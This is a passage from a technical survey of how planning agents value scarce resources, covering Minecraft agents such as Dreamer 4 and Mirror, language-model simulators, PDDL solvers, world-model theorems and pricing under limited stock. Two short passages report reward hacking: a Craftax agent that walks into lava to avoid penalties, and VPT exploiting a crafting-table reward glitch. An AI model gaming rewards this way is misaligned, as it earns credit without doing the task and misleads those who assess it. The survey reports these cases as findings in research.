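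The researchers took saved game states, changed one or two things in each and recorded how the estimated value changed. A diamond is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe. When the researchers varied whether each was present, the value function ranked the combination of diamond and pickaxe highest of the four in 96% of states, compared with 25% for random rankings. Nearby water should matter most to an agent that is short of both water and health, and the estimates fit this pattern in 82% of cases. The figure for food was 83%.

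But the estimate also reflects things other than a resource's usefulness, so it does not directly measure the worth of a particular tool or material. When Naderi and colleagues gave the agent an inventory from late in the game, the estimate fell in 89% of comparisons. Tools help the agent, but they also indicate that it has already earned the points for making them, which it can earn only once.

The agent's behaviour when supplies ran low depended heavily on the reward. In 69% of 10,000 test episodes, it ended the game by walking into lava. Just before, its food, water or energy was almost always at two or below, on a scale that goes up to nine. The game deducts points for health lost to hunger or thirst, but not for dying in lava. The value function had apparently learned to predict the coming shortage, but under these rewards the best response was to end the episode. A two-point penalty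 for dying stopped this behaviour, and the agent then did much better at the two hardest achievements.

### Dreamer 4 and the way to a diamond

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) combined a value function with a learned world model on a much longer task. Its agent, Dreamer 4, had to obtain a diamond in the full game of Minecraft after learning only from recordings of human play. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player cuts wood to make a wooden pickaxe, then uses it to dig stone for a stone pickaxe. With the stone pickaxe, the player mines iron ore, then smelts it in a furnace to make an iron pickaxe, which can mine a diamond. Each tool uses up materials that the player gathered earlier.

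The recordings contained 2,541 hours of video, the players' actions and a log of events such as crafting a tool. First, the world model learned to predict the next frames from the actions. The team then added outputs that imitate the players and predict rewards for each of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, which stayed fixed. Each rollout began at a recorded moment. The policy chose actions, the model predicted what followed, and the reward output estimated whether the agent had completed the task.

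The value function learned from a blend of short and long predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for the target that the value of each state should match:

targetₜ = rₜ + γ((1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λ targetₜ₊₁)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the target uses one predicted reward and relies on the value function for everything after it. At λ = 1, it uses every reward in the rollout and needs the value function only at the end. Values in between limit the influence of both the model's later mistakes and the value function's errors. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the value function predicted, with a penalty for straying too far from the recorded players' actions.

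In the real game, Dreamer 4's policy picks each action from the recent frames without searching through rollouts, so all the planning has already happened during practice.

Hafner and colleagues set γ to 0.997 per action, and the agent acts 20 times a second. A reward therefore loses half its weight for every 11.5 seconds of delay, and a diamond 20 minutes away has almost no weight. The agent could not learn to cut its first tree from the diamond reward alone. The team solved this by dividing the job into tasks, each with its own reward. For the test, they also wrote a sequence of 25 instructions, each with a quantity, beginning with 10 logs and 20 planks.

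The table gives the share of 1,000 one-hour episodes in which the agent obtained each item. All three versions start from the same trained world model.

| Item | Imitation, no task labels | Imitation with task labels | The same, after practice in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 91.6% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Crafting table | 90.6% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Stick | 90.1% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
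| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 77.4% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 22.0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 28.0% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Task labels made the largest difference, raising the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.1% to 16.9% before the agent had practised in the model. Practice then raised the rate to 29.0% and cut the average time to get the pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3, but hardly changed the results for easy items. The team did not test practice without task labels, so it is unclear how much practice alone would have helped.

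The world model also helped independently of rollouts. An agent that imitated players with task labels, without first learning to predict video, made an iron pickaxe in only 0.6% of episodes. This agent also saw less of the data, so not all of the gap comes from video prediction.

Success drops most sharply at the last step. The agent found a diamond in seven of 1,000 episodes, so the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 1.4%. Only about one iron pickaxe in 41 led to a diamond, even though the agent typically had more than 45 minutes left. There are no intermediate instructions or rewards between using the iron pickaxe and mining a diamond. The average times for the two items are about seven minutes apart, or almost 9,000 actions. Over that many actions, the discount shrinks the reward to less than a billionth of its value, which may explain much of the drop. Dreamer 4's training uses only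 whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, so tiny values do not rule out learning, but errors in the estimates can easily exceed them. Diamonds are also rare and hard to find, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

### Who kept the budget in Minecraft

Making the iron pickaxe is weaker evidence than it first appears that an agent can manage materials over thousands of steps, because people worked out in advance how much of each material it would need. The instructions specify eight cobblestones before the furnace, and three iron ingots and two sticks before the iron pickaxe, which is exactly what those recipes use.

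The value function also estimates the reward for the current task only. A policy that is crafting sticks therefore gets no reward for saving planks for the next crafting table, and would save them only if it had learned the habit from the recorded players. The agent never has to decide whether wood is worth more as a tool or as a table, because the task list determines which to make. It did have to manage some materials without instructions. For example, the list doesn't mention fuel, which a furnace needs, yet the agent smelted iron in 39.5% of episodes.

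Practice inside the model could teach only a limited amount about materials, because the model simulates them unreliably. Human players could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the newer model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. An imagined player may open the inventory and find different materials from those gathered a minute earlier.

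Intermediate rewards carry their own risk, because an agent may earn them without gaining what it needs for the next step. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how an earlier Minecraft agent, OpenAI's VPT, found a glitch that triggered the reward for a crafting table without producing a usable table or spending the wood. The agent got the reward but could not make a wooden pickaxe, which requires a table.

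In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Dreamer 4's predecessor, Dreamer 3, became the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human recordings or a specially ordered series of lessons. Every agent the team trained found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. But Dreamer 3 received its inventory as separate data, which made its materials easier to track, and it could craft with simplified commands. Dreamer 4 saw only the screen and had to drag items around with a mouse. Like Dreamer 3, the agent in *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) receives its inventory alongside the picture.

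### Successors in 2026

The strongest recent result on the same offline task comes from Mirror, a system that plans without a value function (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*). Its video planner, which has 14 billion parameters, generates the next frames that a skilled player would see. A second network has the smaller job of working out the key presses and mouse movements that would produce those frames. When it learned from recorded actions without playing the game, Mirror obtained diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4's rate was 0.7%, so Mirror's would be about one episode in twenty.

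Mirror can also learn without recorded actions or rewards. The agent tries to follow the video plan in the game, usually fails at first, and stores what its actions did. Even failed attempts give the second network correct examples of which actions lead to which changes. Random variation in the actions eventually gets the agent past a step it has not mastered, such as breaking its first block, and it then learns from that success. It reached the iron pickaxe this way. The video planner always starts from frames the agent has seen in the game, so errors in old plans do not accumulate. It can use more than five minutes of past video.

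Mirror's planner predicts what an expert would see next, not what would follow from a chosen action, so it cannot directly compare two uses for the same three iron ingots. Materials affect its plans only because the players it learned from acted differently depending on what was in their inventory. That may work well for familiar recipes, but it helps little with shortages those players never faced.

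Other researchers have kept the Dreamer approach and worked on its weak points. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which feeds the updated policy's experience back into the model so that the model also learns from the new states the policy visits. Another method, Horizon Imagination, generates several future frames in parallel, which makes longer rollouts practical.

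The 0.7% result applies to one way of learning, and AI can do far more in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four agents built on Google's language model finished the game by writing 2,783 short programs. They took 27 hours and died 605 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. They received their status as text and used a software library that reported the positions of blocks and creatures, so they did not have to infer quantities from pictures.

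### Predicting only what affects value

Dreamer 4's model has to generate whole frames, even though most of their content has no effect on the reward. DeepMind's MuZero avoids this. Zidan and colleagues describe it as reaching superhuman performance in several domains without knowing the rules, using a model that predicts only what is needed for planning. For each imagined move, the model predicts the reward, the value of the resulting position and which moves look promising, without reconstructing the board. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues generalized this idea in 2020 as value equivalence. A model is value equivalent to the world, for a given set of policies and value functions, if the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state is the same in both, even if the model is wrong about everything else.

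Whether a value-equivalent model represents a budget depends on the tasks it is built for. If the delivery robot only ever had to collect the parcel, any starting charge of seven units or more would have the same value, so the model could treat seven units and ten as one state. If the robot then also had to deliver the parcel, ten units would be enough and seven would not, but a model that had merged the two could not distinguish them. Such a model is compact when the job is fixed but may fail when a resource acquires a new use.

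### Planning at two time scales

A planner can also break a distant goal into nearer ones, an approach that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers important for human-level AI. In the robot experiments described earlier, subgoals worked well, but they came from an expert's solution. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a second world model to produce the subgoals.

The second model works on a slower time scale. During training, a network compresses the actions between two moments in a recording into a short list of numbers called a macro-action. For a robot arm, four numbers represent a movement lasting anywhere from a fraction of a second to several seconds. The slow model learns to predict the features of the later moment from the earlier moment and the macro-action. Both models represent a scene with the same kind of features, so the fast model can use the slow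 model's predictions directly.

The planner first searches over macro-actions for a sequence whose predicted final state is closest to the goal image. The first predicted state on that path becomes the subgoal. The planner then uses the fast model to search for ordinary movements that reach the subgoal, carries out the first movement and starts again from the new camera image. On the robot arm, each search looked two steps ahead. Together, the two searches needed about 98,000 predictions per decision, compared with 216,000 for the single planner in the same experiment, which looked six steps ahead.

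The researchers compared the two models' errors on recordings from real robots that neither had seen in training. The fast model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the slow model was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds. This was because the slow model reached two seconds in a single prediction, while the fast model needed up to 16 and its errors accumulated. The researchers compared predictions only up to two seconds ahead, which is long for an arm but far shorter than the delivery robot's 17 minutes.

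The table shows how the slow model affected success in three settings. The arm was real and the other two settings were simulations.

| Task | Fast model only | Fast and slow models |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: move a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Robot arm: move a box | 0% | 60% |
| Robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push a block, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push a block, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
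| Push a block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, 5 to 8 squares | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, 9 to 12 squares | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, 13 to 16 squares | 44% | 83% |

The gains grow with distance, as they should if the slow model helps with distant goals. The result for the hardest mazes is less certain, because the fast model scored 63% on them in a separate comparison in the same paper, instead of 44%. Larger fast models did not close the gap, so the slow model's extra parameters are unlikely to explain it.

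In its own tests, Meta gave V-JEPA 2-AC, the arm's fast planner, photographs of the intermediate stages. With only a photograph of the finished job, the planner failed in all 100 trials. When the researchers gave it a single photograph of the grasp, it succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The fast model evidently predicted the movements well enough but lacked an intermediate target. The slow model provided most of the benefit of the grasp photograph without human help.

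The fast planner must also be able to reach the subgoals. When macro-actions contained too few numbers, the slow model's plans did not lead to the goal, and when they contained too many, it produced subgoals that the fast planner could not reach by moving steadily towards them. Four numbers worked best for the arm. Most of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in estimating depth, which suggests that a coarse subgoal omits details the fast planner needs.

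In principle, this arrangement suits limited resources well. A slow model could cover the delivery robot's whole trip in a few steps. If its features included the battery charge, it could predict that the robot would run out of power on the direct route before reaching the workshop. The planner would then choose the charger as its first subgoal.

The problem arises when the slow planner passes the subgoal to the fast planner. A robot at the charger with ten units of charge looks almost the same as one with six, so a planner that compares features may treat the subgoal as reached as soon as the robot arrives. Replanning would help only if the robot's current features showed how much charge it had. The fast planner also receives no limit on the time or energy it may use to reach the subgoal. Macro-actions vary in duration, but the slow model predicts only the resulting features, so the slow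 planner cannot add up the durations and compare them with a deadline.

A subgoal could include such limits explicitly, for example "be at the post room by minute 12 with at least six units". The experiments did not test this. The paper proposes letting the fast planner send information back to the slow one, which might also reveal that a subgoal takes more time or resources than the slow model allowed for.

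### Choosing among a policy's proposals

A world model can predict what an action will do, but it cannot propose one, so the planners described so far sample hundreds or thousands of mostly useless action sequences to find a good one. Robot policies known as vision-language-action models instead turn a camera image and a written instruction directly into plausible movements, without checking where those movements lead.

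*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* combined the two on the simulated Meta-World tasks. At each step, the policy π₀, which the team had trained further on these tasks, proposed eight action sequences. The world model predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the first step of the sequence whose predicted result came closest to a nearby subgoal. Average success on 16 tasks rose from 65% with the policy alone to 77%, and no task got worse. In a test on seven of the tasks, using more than 16 proposals did not raise success further.

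On those seven tasks, using the learned model to choose among proposals achieved 82% of the improvement achieved with a perfect simulator, so more accurate predictions would have added little. An untrained model with the same subgoals and proposals did worse than the policy alone, so the learned predictions were necessary. But the subgoals again came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which the policy never saw. The gain of 12 percentage points was measured with that help, and an agent working on its own would need another source of subgoals.

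On variants of familiar tasks, selection raised success from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or new kinds of movement, both methods stayed near zero. Selection can help only if at least one proposal is good. If each of eight proposals had an independent 10% chance of being good, at least one would be good 57% of the time. If each had a 1% chance, that would fall to 8%. Proposals from one policy tend to share mistakes, so the real chances are probably lower.

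The same limitation applies to resources. A policy that learned from robots with full batteries might propose eight slightly different ways of driving down the direct corridor. The world model would pick the smoothest one, and the robot would still run out of charge. The score did not account for the time and energy a proposal would use, as in the team's other experiments.

However, a budget would be easier to add here than in a search over thousands of random sequences or in a learned value, because there are only a few complete proposals. An ordinary program with an exact record of the charge could reject any proposal that would leave the robot unable to reach the charger, and the world model would choose among the rest. This would prevent the robot from getting stranded, but it would not determine how long to charge or which errand should get the last few units, because both depend on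 what the robot will have to do later.

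## What language models can predict about the consequences of actions

A planner deciding how long the delivery robot should charge needs information about which errands are likely to follow, and people write down this kind of information more often than they film it. A language model learns from what people have written, so it might predict consequences that video doesn't show, such as how a supplier will respond to an unpaid invoice.

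Researchers make two claims about language models' ability to predict the consequences of actions. The first is that a language model can simulate an environment when asked what an action would do. The second is that a capable agent already has an internal world model, whether or not anyone asks it for predictions. These claims need different evidence, because a model might describe consequences well but not use those predictions when it acts.

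### Simulating tasks on a computer

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is an early measurement of how simulation degrades with length. It tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on web and desktop tasks. For single steps, each model saw the current screen and an action, then picked the true next screen from two similar candidates. The models were right in 77, 81 and 86 of 100 cases, respectively. For whole tasks, each model wrote out all the steps in advance, and a language model judged whether the plan agreed with a tutorial for that software. The plans agreed in 50%, 55% and 65% of cases.

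The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, since guessing gets half of the single steps right but almost never produces a correct plan. More informatively, the models' scores rose to 90%, 85% and 95% when they could read retrieved tutorials before planning. The tutorials made the test partly open-book, because the judge's standard also came from a tutorial. Still, the gain suggests that the models mainly lacked facts about the particular software, and could put the steps in order once they had those facts.

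The R-WoM system gives tutorials to a language model while it predicts the results of each action an agent proposes. WebDreamer, which predicts results without tutorials, stopped improving when it looked more than about two steps ahead. With tutorials, the success rate kept rising up to three steps and then fell. On a set of desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28% without simulation, 31% with WebDreamer and 39% with R-WoM.

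The benefit was smaller on tasks that had no ready-made tutorials, for which the team generated tutorials from recordings of other tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 45.8% of these tasks without simulation, 46.4% with WebDreamer and 49.3% with R-WoM. Switching from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.5 helped far more than simulation did, raising the score without simulation from 32% to 46%.

### Predicting ten steps in one pass

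In October 2026, *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* extended the test to longer horizons and trained models specifically to simulate. It used simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), text adventure games (Jericho) and a simulated subscription company (CEO-Bench). The models received the history and the agent's next actions, then predicted what the agent would observe up to 10 steps later, or up to 20 in the games. To compare horizons fairly, the researchers kept the predicted moment fixed and moved the starting point back.

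In this method, the language model first condenses the history into a written description of the state. It then reads all the planned actions at once and lists the changes each would cause, such as a fall in the number of subscribers. Ordinary code applies these changes and copies everything else unchanged. Finally, the language model turns the resulting description into a predicted observation. The model never uses one predicted state to predict the next, which limits compounding error.

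The model had no correct state descriptions to learn from, so the researchers started with examples written by GPT-5.2 and kept those that led to accurate predictions. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for accuracy at the end of the sequence and at the steps in between. They also rewarded it when its written state gave a better prediction than the raw history did.

The table gives results for the simulated company. The score, out of 100, combines predictions of cash, individual subscribers, business seats and open issues.

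| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changes | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.2, not trained on the company | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Trained model, one step at a time | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained model, straight to the end | 89.0 | 82.7 | 74.8 |
| Trained model that lists changes | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

A forecast of no change scores 90 at one step, so the high scores in that column are weak evidence of predictive ability. At ten steps, GPT-5.2 scores ten points higher than that forecast, which shows that it can predict some real change even without training on the company. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so GPT-5.2's score is not an upper limit for language models in general.

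The new method is sometimes less accurate than other methods at short range. In the text adventures, the model that predicted one step at a time from the raw history had an average error of 0.2 points in the game score after one step, compared with 1.3 for the new method. After 20 steps, the step-by-step model's error was 4.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the new method.

Accurate forecasts can still rank actions wrongly, so the researchers also tested whether the predictions depended on the actions. They continued one company history under three different policies, including aggressive growth and cost cutting. They measured whether a forecast for one policy was closer to that policy's real outcome than to the outcomes of the other two, then subtracted the result for a forecaster that did not know the policy. The new method scored 0.024, a small but statistically significant advantage over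 that forecaster. The two trained models that predicted from the raw history scored −0.040 and −0.036, although their forecasts were fairly accurate overall.

Another experiment inserted a false note into the state description, saying that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. This lowered the score of a model that fed its predicted states back in by 11.1 points on average, but the new model's by only 1.7. The paper treats the smaller drop as robustness to errors. But a weekly loss would add up, so a model that used the note should have been further off at ten steps than at one. The new model's drop instead shrank from 3.0 points at one step to 0.1 at ten. It may have made little use of the note, in which case it might also underestimate a real drain on cash. The study did not test whether any of these forecasts lead to better plans.

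### Looking up facts before predicting

A simulator that works only from its prompt has to guess whatever the prompt leaves out. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling without Environment Replica*, let a language model read files and query databases in the real system, without changing anything, before it predicts the result of an action. If the action calls for an exact change, such as replacing a word throughout a document, the model writes a short program and uses the program's output as the prediction.

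The agent tries several complete plans in this simulator and runs only the best one on the real system. With GPT-5.4 as the simulator and 16 candidate plans, the agent completed 77% of tasks on a benchmark of customer service for a shop. It completed 11% when the same model predicted each result in a single pass from a fixed prompt. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, the figures were 54% and 6%.

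These large gaps probably have more to do with missing facts than with a poor grasp of consequences. A model can't deduce what a customer ordered if the order isn't in the prompt. Selecting all the relevant records in advance is also difficult, because one record often shows which to read next. Suppose the needed fact is three lookups away and each lookup has ten possible results. The team's proof implies that a simulator that uses each record to choose the next needs at most four reads, whereas one that must choose every record beforehand needs nearly 1,000 to be almost always right.

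### Formal planning problems and solvers

Formal planning problems are a stricter test, because a program can check whether every step of a plan is possible. Researchers often write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). For each action, a PDDL file lists the conditions that must hold beforehand and the changes that follow. In a version of the language that allows numbers, the robot's trip to the post room would require seven units of charge and subtract seven. A search program called a solver looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It updates the state exactly after each action, so it can't send the robot out with an empty battery.

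*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares plans that language models write directly with plans produced through PDDL. It uses four sets of problems from the PlanBench benchmark, including truck deliveries and block-stacking problems with disguised names. With PDDL, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three sets and over 90% in the fourth, but it did much worse without it. Using PDDL, GPT-5 mini's average score rose from 77% to 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 75% to 90%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 97% with or without PDDL.

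PDDL also made the results more even. GPT-5 mini's scores on the four sets had a standard deviation of 23 points without it and less than 2 with it. Disguised names may explain part of this, since a name's usual meaning may mislead a language model, while a solver treats every name as an arbitrary label. The Gemini 3 Flash result shows that some models no longer need PDDL on these problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) likewise concludes that the best language models compete with specialised planning programs.

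But these PlanBench problems, in their standard form, have no fuel tanks, weight limits or deadlines. A plan succeeds if its steps are possible in the given order, however long it takes. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under temporal constraints written in ordinary language, comes somewhat closer to testing such limits. We can't tell from high PlanBench scores whether the same models would notice that the delivery robot's direct route leaves it stranded.

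For such a problem, a solver would guarantee only that the plan fits the PDDL file. If the language model wrote that the trip uses six units of charge when it actually uses seven, the solver's plan would fit the file but might leave the robot without enough charge to finish the trip.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves mathematically that, under certain conditions, a capable agent must contain a world model. The agent in the proof receives a goal and then chooses actions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

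The proof assumes that the agent is competent at all goals up to a certain depth. For each goal, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. If δ is 0.2 and a perfect agent succeeds 90% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state and P̂ is the estimate, the error satisfies

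|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of one half and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.01 at a depth of 5,001. An agent with half the best possible success rate gives an error of at most 0.14 at a depth of 51. The bound shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, for any failure rate below 1.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose 30% of a supplier's deliveries are late. If the agent presses a green button, it succeeds when at most k of the next 20 deliveries are late. If it presses a red button, it succeeds when more than k are late. With k = 5, green succeeds 42% of the time, so a perfect agent presses red. With k = 6, green succeeds 61% of the time, so it presses green. This switch shows that the agent's choices fit a rate of about six late deliveries in 20, or 30%, although the agent never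 states a probability. With more deliveries, the switch locates the rate more precisely, which is why longer goals give a tighter bound. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late.

An agent with only immediate goals does not need to know these probabilities. If one supplier delivers on time more often than another, the agent can always choose the better one without knowing whether the rates are 90% and 60% or 55% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on such goals reveal nothing definite about any transition probability.

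They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with more records could handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the bound. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

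### Why the theorem does not cover a company with a budget

The theorem alone can't show that any particular language model has an accurate world model, because someone would first have to show that the language model is competent at the required goals. It is more useful for showing that an agent without an accurate world model must fail at some long goals. Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem proves only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

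Even a perfect agent can be badly wrong about rare events. If an event such as the failure of a company's only supplier has a probability of 1%, the bound at a depth of 51 allows an error of about two percentage points, so the agent's choices could be consistent with the event never happening.

The theorem leaves out much of what makes planning with limited resources difficult. Its proof assumes a finite number of states, fixed rules, and an agent that sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Scarce resources often break this assumption, because a robot with a dead battery can't return to its charger and a company that has closed may not be able to reopen. The goals have no deadlines, and the agent can take as long as it likes to prepare each trial.

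Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments where the agent can't see the whole state. Cifuentes also proved that much simpler goals are enough to recover the probabilities if the agent doesn't choose at random.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the goals refer to the true state and an agent can achieve one without noticing. After the first choice between two bets, the agent can succeed by moving at random until the right situations have come up often enough. It must know the odds, but it doesn't have to keep track of where it is or how much stock it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized, and that an agent whose goals refer only to what it can observe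 may not need to know the underlying world.

### Good taxi routes without a coherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of taxi routes, shows that a model can perform well on ordinary tasks without an accurate world model. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". The models never saw a map. One was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third on random walks.

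The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of its attempts on new pairs of places. But when the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions, the result contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. They found similar problems with the other models.

To measure coherence, the team compared how a model continued after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. The valid continuations are identical, so a model that tracks its location correctly should accept the same ones after either route. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the random-walk model scored 0.50, where a perfect map would score 1. Older language models had similar trouble with a seating puzzle. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on coherence when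 different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible.

The team then forced the taxi to take random detours. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid, meaning every turn followed a real street and the route ended at the destination.

| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
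| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The training routes in the first row had about 40 turns on average. If the test routes were similar, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in about a third of them. Success fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most of the affected routes fail.

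This does not contradict the theorem, which requires competence at all goals up to a given depth. The model trained on shortest routes is competent at one kind of goal but fails at closely related ones.

### What the random-walk model had learned

In September 2026, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas) partly revised this account by showing that the same random-walk model had a good map and used it. The researchers examined the model's internal activity instead of drawing a map from its directions. From that activity, they could read the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and they could recover where a street leads in 89% of cases. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the model usually chose a turn that was correct from there.

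The model's errors came mainly from losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. If the pattern for the true position becomes weak, a similar pattern can take over, and the model chooses a turn for the wrong intersection. This happens most often when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test in which the illegal turns occurred.

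Beckmann and colleagues confirmed that losing track of position explains much of the model's incoherent map by strengthening the signal for the correct position throughout each ride. The share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. The model remained unreliable in a test with forced detours, where its success rate rose only from 63% to 72% and about three-quarters of the failures remained.

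Beckmann and colleagues found no hidden map in the models trained on shortest routes. In the smaller of the two, they could reliably read the position for only 13% of intersections and recover 24% of the street connections. That model had learned the general direction of the destination, which is enough for many ordinary routes. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore still holds for the model that was best at finding short routes.

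The difference between the models seems to come mostly from their training data. Random walks include turns that a sensible driver would avoid, so they show how to continue from almost anywhere, while shortest routes show only what happens when every turn is right. Records from a well-run company have the same weakness as shortest routes, because they contain few examples of what follows a bad order or a missed payment. A model trained on them might give good advice at first but worse advice after the company makes a serious mistake.

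## How agents value scarce resources and keep their commitments

A rental manager can correctly forecast that a customer will pay 10 yuan for the shop's only tent today and still earn less by accepting, because another customer might pay 30 tomorrow. The forecast covers only the result of renting the tent to the first customer. To decide, the manager also needs to know the tent's opportunity cost, which is what it could earn otherwise.

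### The price of a unit in stock

Let V(t, c) be the expected income from day t onwards for a seller who holds c units that morning and makes the best choices from then on. Selling a unit today leaves c − 1 units for tomorrow. The opportunity cost is the difference this makes to tomorrow's value, so the seller should accept an offer if

offer ≥ V(t+1, c) − V(t+1, c−1)

*Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) uses this difference to decide whether to sell a seat at a low fare or keep it for a later passenger. V is a value function like those of the planners described earlier, and its inputs are time and stock.

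Suppose a seller has one unit and three days to sell it. One offer arrives each day, and it is 10 with probability 0.7 or 30 with probability 0.3. The seller can find the best plan by working backward from the last day. An unsold unit is worthless after that day, so the seller should take any offer then, which earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 on average. On the second day, waiting is worth 16, so the seller should refuse 10 and accept 30, which makes the unit worth 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 30 = 20.2 at the start of that day. On the first day, waiting is worth 20.2, so the seller should again hold out for 30. This plan earns 0.7 × 20.2 + 0.3 × 30 = 23.14 on average. A seller who knows the same odds but takes the first offer earns 16 on average, or 31% less.

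The table gives the opportunity cost of selling one unit for different amounts of stock.

| Units in stock | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The units are all identical, but on the first day a seller with one or two should refuse an offer of 10, and a seller with three should accept it, because there are only three offers to come.

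In this example, the seller should refuse 10 before the last day, no matter how rare offers of 30 are, because no later offer is lower than 10. The forecast matters more when some days may bring no offer. If an offer came on only half of the days, a single unit would be worth 8 at the start of the last day and 12 at the start of the second. The seller should then accept 10 on the second day but still refuse it on the first.

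These calculations are easy for one product but quickly become impossible when customers want several products together. In *Bellman Error Minimization Via Linear Programming Normalization*, Yu (2019) gives an example with ten resources, 100 units of each, and 1,000 time steps, which allow about 10²³ combinations of stock and time. *Operational Research* (2023) notes that exact opportunity costs are often available only for a single resource, such as one flight, and that companies usually split larger problems into single-resource ones. In Yu's four simulated cases, accepting requests in order of arrival earned 10% to 33% less than a standard approximation that splits the problem this way. A neural network that estimated V came within 0.4% of that approximation in every case.

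### A rental shop with a limit on its capital

Rented equipment comes back, so renting it out prevents other uses only on certain days. *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether language model agents can handle such choices by having them run a simulated outdoor-equipment shop in Beijing for 200 days. CEO-Bench and EnterpriseArena simulate managing a whole company, while OutfitterBench focuses on promises about equipment that may be elsewhere when the customer arrives.

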